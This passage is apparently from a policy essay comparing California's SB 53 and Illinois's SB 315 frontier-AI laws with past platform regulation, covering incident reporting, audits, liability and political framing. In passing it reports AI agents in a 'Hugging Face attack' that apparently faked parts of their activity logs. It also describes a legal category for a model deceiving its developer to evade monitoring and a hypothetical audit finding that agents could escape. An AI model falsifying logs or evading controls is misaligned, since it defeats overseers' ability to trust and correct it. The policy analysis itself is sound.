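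Legislators can also limit lawsuits without granting immunity. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California traded away liability provisions in SB 53 after the industry lobbied against them. Illinois's SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue under it. Neither choice stops an attorney general from using older laws, as Bonta did.

Liability isn't enough on its own, however. Juries didn't find against platforms over addictive design until 2026, and a company that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to pay the damages.

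### Require disclosure and outside access

In 2021 legislators learned what Facebook's researchers had found about Instagram and teenagers because an employee, Frances Haugen, had copied internal documents. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow how posts spread. Outsiders who depend on a company's goodwill can lose access when their findings embarrass it.

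One objection from the race argument is that published safety reports could teach Chinese developers something or show hackers where to attack. California's SB 53 addresses this by letting companies remove from published reports trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or national security, provided they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law.

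SB 53's larger weakness is how little companies have to report. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

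The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the last kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met its first conditions, but doubted that the attack showed a high enough risk of catastrophe. On 10 August a state official told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold". The state made this judgment before some of the most relevant evidence was public. Later that month, the research group METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce such evidence, so a law shouldn't make companies establish it before they have to report. Even when an incident is reportable, the company has to provide little more than a date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies.

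OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Companies would have to watch these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI, a leading American developer, evidently thinks it can meet this requirement and stay ahead, though smaller companies might find it harder.

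Outside access needs similar changes. METR and another group, Redwood Research, could investigate the attack because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked.

From 2028, SB 315 will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other and that the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)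 points out, so a company that promises little could pass easily.

The lesson from platform regulation still holds if officials receive more information than the public, and receive it earlier. Confidential reports address most of the worry about helping China, but they leave voters dependent on officials to act on the information.

### Let states experiment

State social media laws gave legislators and judges several approaches to compare, from parental consent to age checks by app stores. Many of these laws met legal obstacles in court, and other states could learn from the ones that failed which approaches were legally risky.

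The race argument's main objection to state AI laws is the cost of complying with many different ones. On frontier safety, state laws differ less than the phrase "50 sets of rules" suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois use "the same core regulatory template", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right, because the laws share their main definitions but add different duties.

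| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Independent audit | No requirement | Every year from 2028 |
| Federal rules that can replace state ones | Incident reporting rules that are at least as strict | Rules that are at least as strict and include independent audits |

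The provision in the last row matters for the race objection because it lets a company follow one federal rule instead of several state ones if Congress or a federal agency writes a good enough substitute. OpenAI calls its own version of this approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible laws that later become a national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports legislators' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so their shared rules already affect much of the industry.

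But states learn less when they copy one another. All three laws define a critical safety incident the same way, so all three have the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The Illinois audits are a real experiment, but they are harder to evaluate than age checks, which researchers can study by comparing teenagers in states with and without them. The same few AI companies operate in every state, and an audit of a company's safety framework affects its work everywhere.

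States are also badly placed to judge threats to national security because they lack classified information, and they can't make agreements with China. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead in such cases and criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about unreleased models. The lesson holds for reporting, audits and consumer protection, where a state's mistake does fairly little harm, but not for decisions about whether the country should stop developing a dangerous model, which need a federal law.

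### Avoid a frame that one party will reject

Efforts to protect elections from Russian propaganda lost Republican support when they began to affect posts by Trump's supporters. The goal of beating China looks like a safer basis for AI rules because politicians in both parties share it. Dorsey and the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act have both used it to argue for regulation.

A rule justified as a way to win the race becomes vulnerable whenever it slows a company down. Suppose an audit delays a model by three weeks but finds a way its agents could escape. People who supported audits to prevent accidents would think the audit had worked, but those who supported them to help America win might now oppose them.

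In SB 53's opening statement of purpose, California's legislators wrote about hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and the state's own lead in AI, but didn't mention China. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. Republicans in one state legislature don't represent those in Congress, but the votes show that a frontier safety law can win support from both parties without depending on rivalry with China.

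Even so, legislators can't count on any frame to last. Critics of SB 1047 called its supporters "doomers". The members of Congress who opposed the bill included the Democrats Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, so a safety argument can also divide a party.

The judgments a law requires of officials probably matter more than how politicians describe it. SB 53 bars companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A hostile attorney general could misuse that ban, but it would be harder to use against a chatbot's opinion of a president than a law against "misinformation" would be. This lesson still holds when politicians describe an AI law as part of a race with China.

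### What platform history cannot settle

No American platform law has tested what happens when one country regulates its companies while a rival's companies keep improving without similar rules. American platforms had few serious foreign competitors until TikTok, and Congress then forced TikTok's owner to sell instead of regulating the product. Child-safety laws and the European Union's platform rules apply to both TikTok and Instagram, so they don't provide the comparison either.

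The two technologies can also do harm at different speeds. Legislators could spend years learning from the harm social media did and still regulate it afterwards. Parson warns that a few decades without many deaths may not prove that a government is managing a rare but enormous risk well. The same is true of a few years of frontier AI without many deaths.

Some comparisons avoid the race argument because they concern products more than research. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* lists five features of social media that harmed society and that AI shares, starting with advertising. A limit on advertising in chatbots would apply to every company serving Americans, and the race objection to it would be weak unless the lost revenue would have funded a large part of frontier research.

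The new state laws may provide better evidence about frontier rules. California has to start publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027, without naming companies, and the Illinois audits begin a year later. Researchers could then check whether American releases slow down and whether Chinese models catch up faster. They would have trouble isolating the cause, because chip supplies, spending and training methods will also change. Release dates already vary by weeks for ordinary commercial reasons, so a delay of a few days from a safety rule would be almost impossible to detect.
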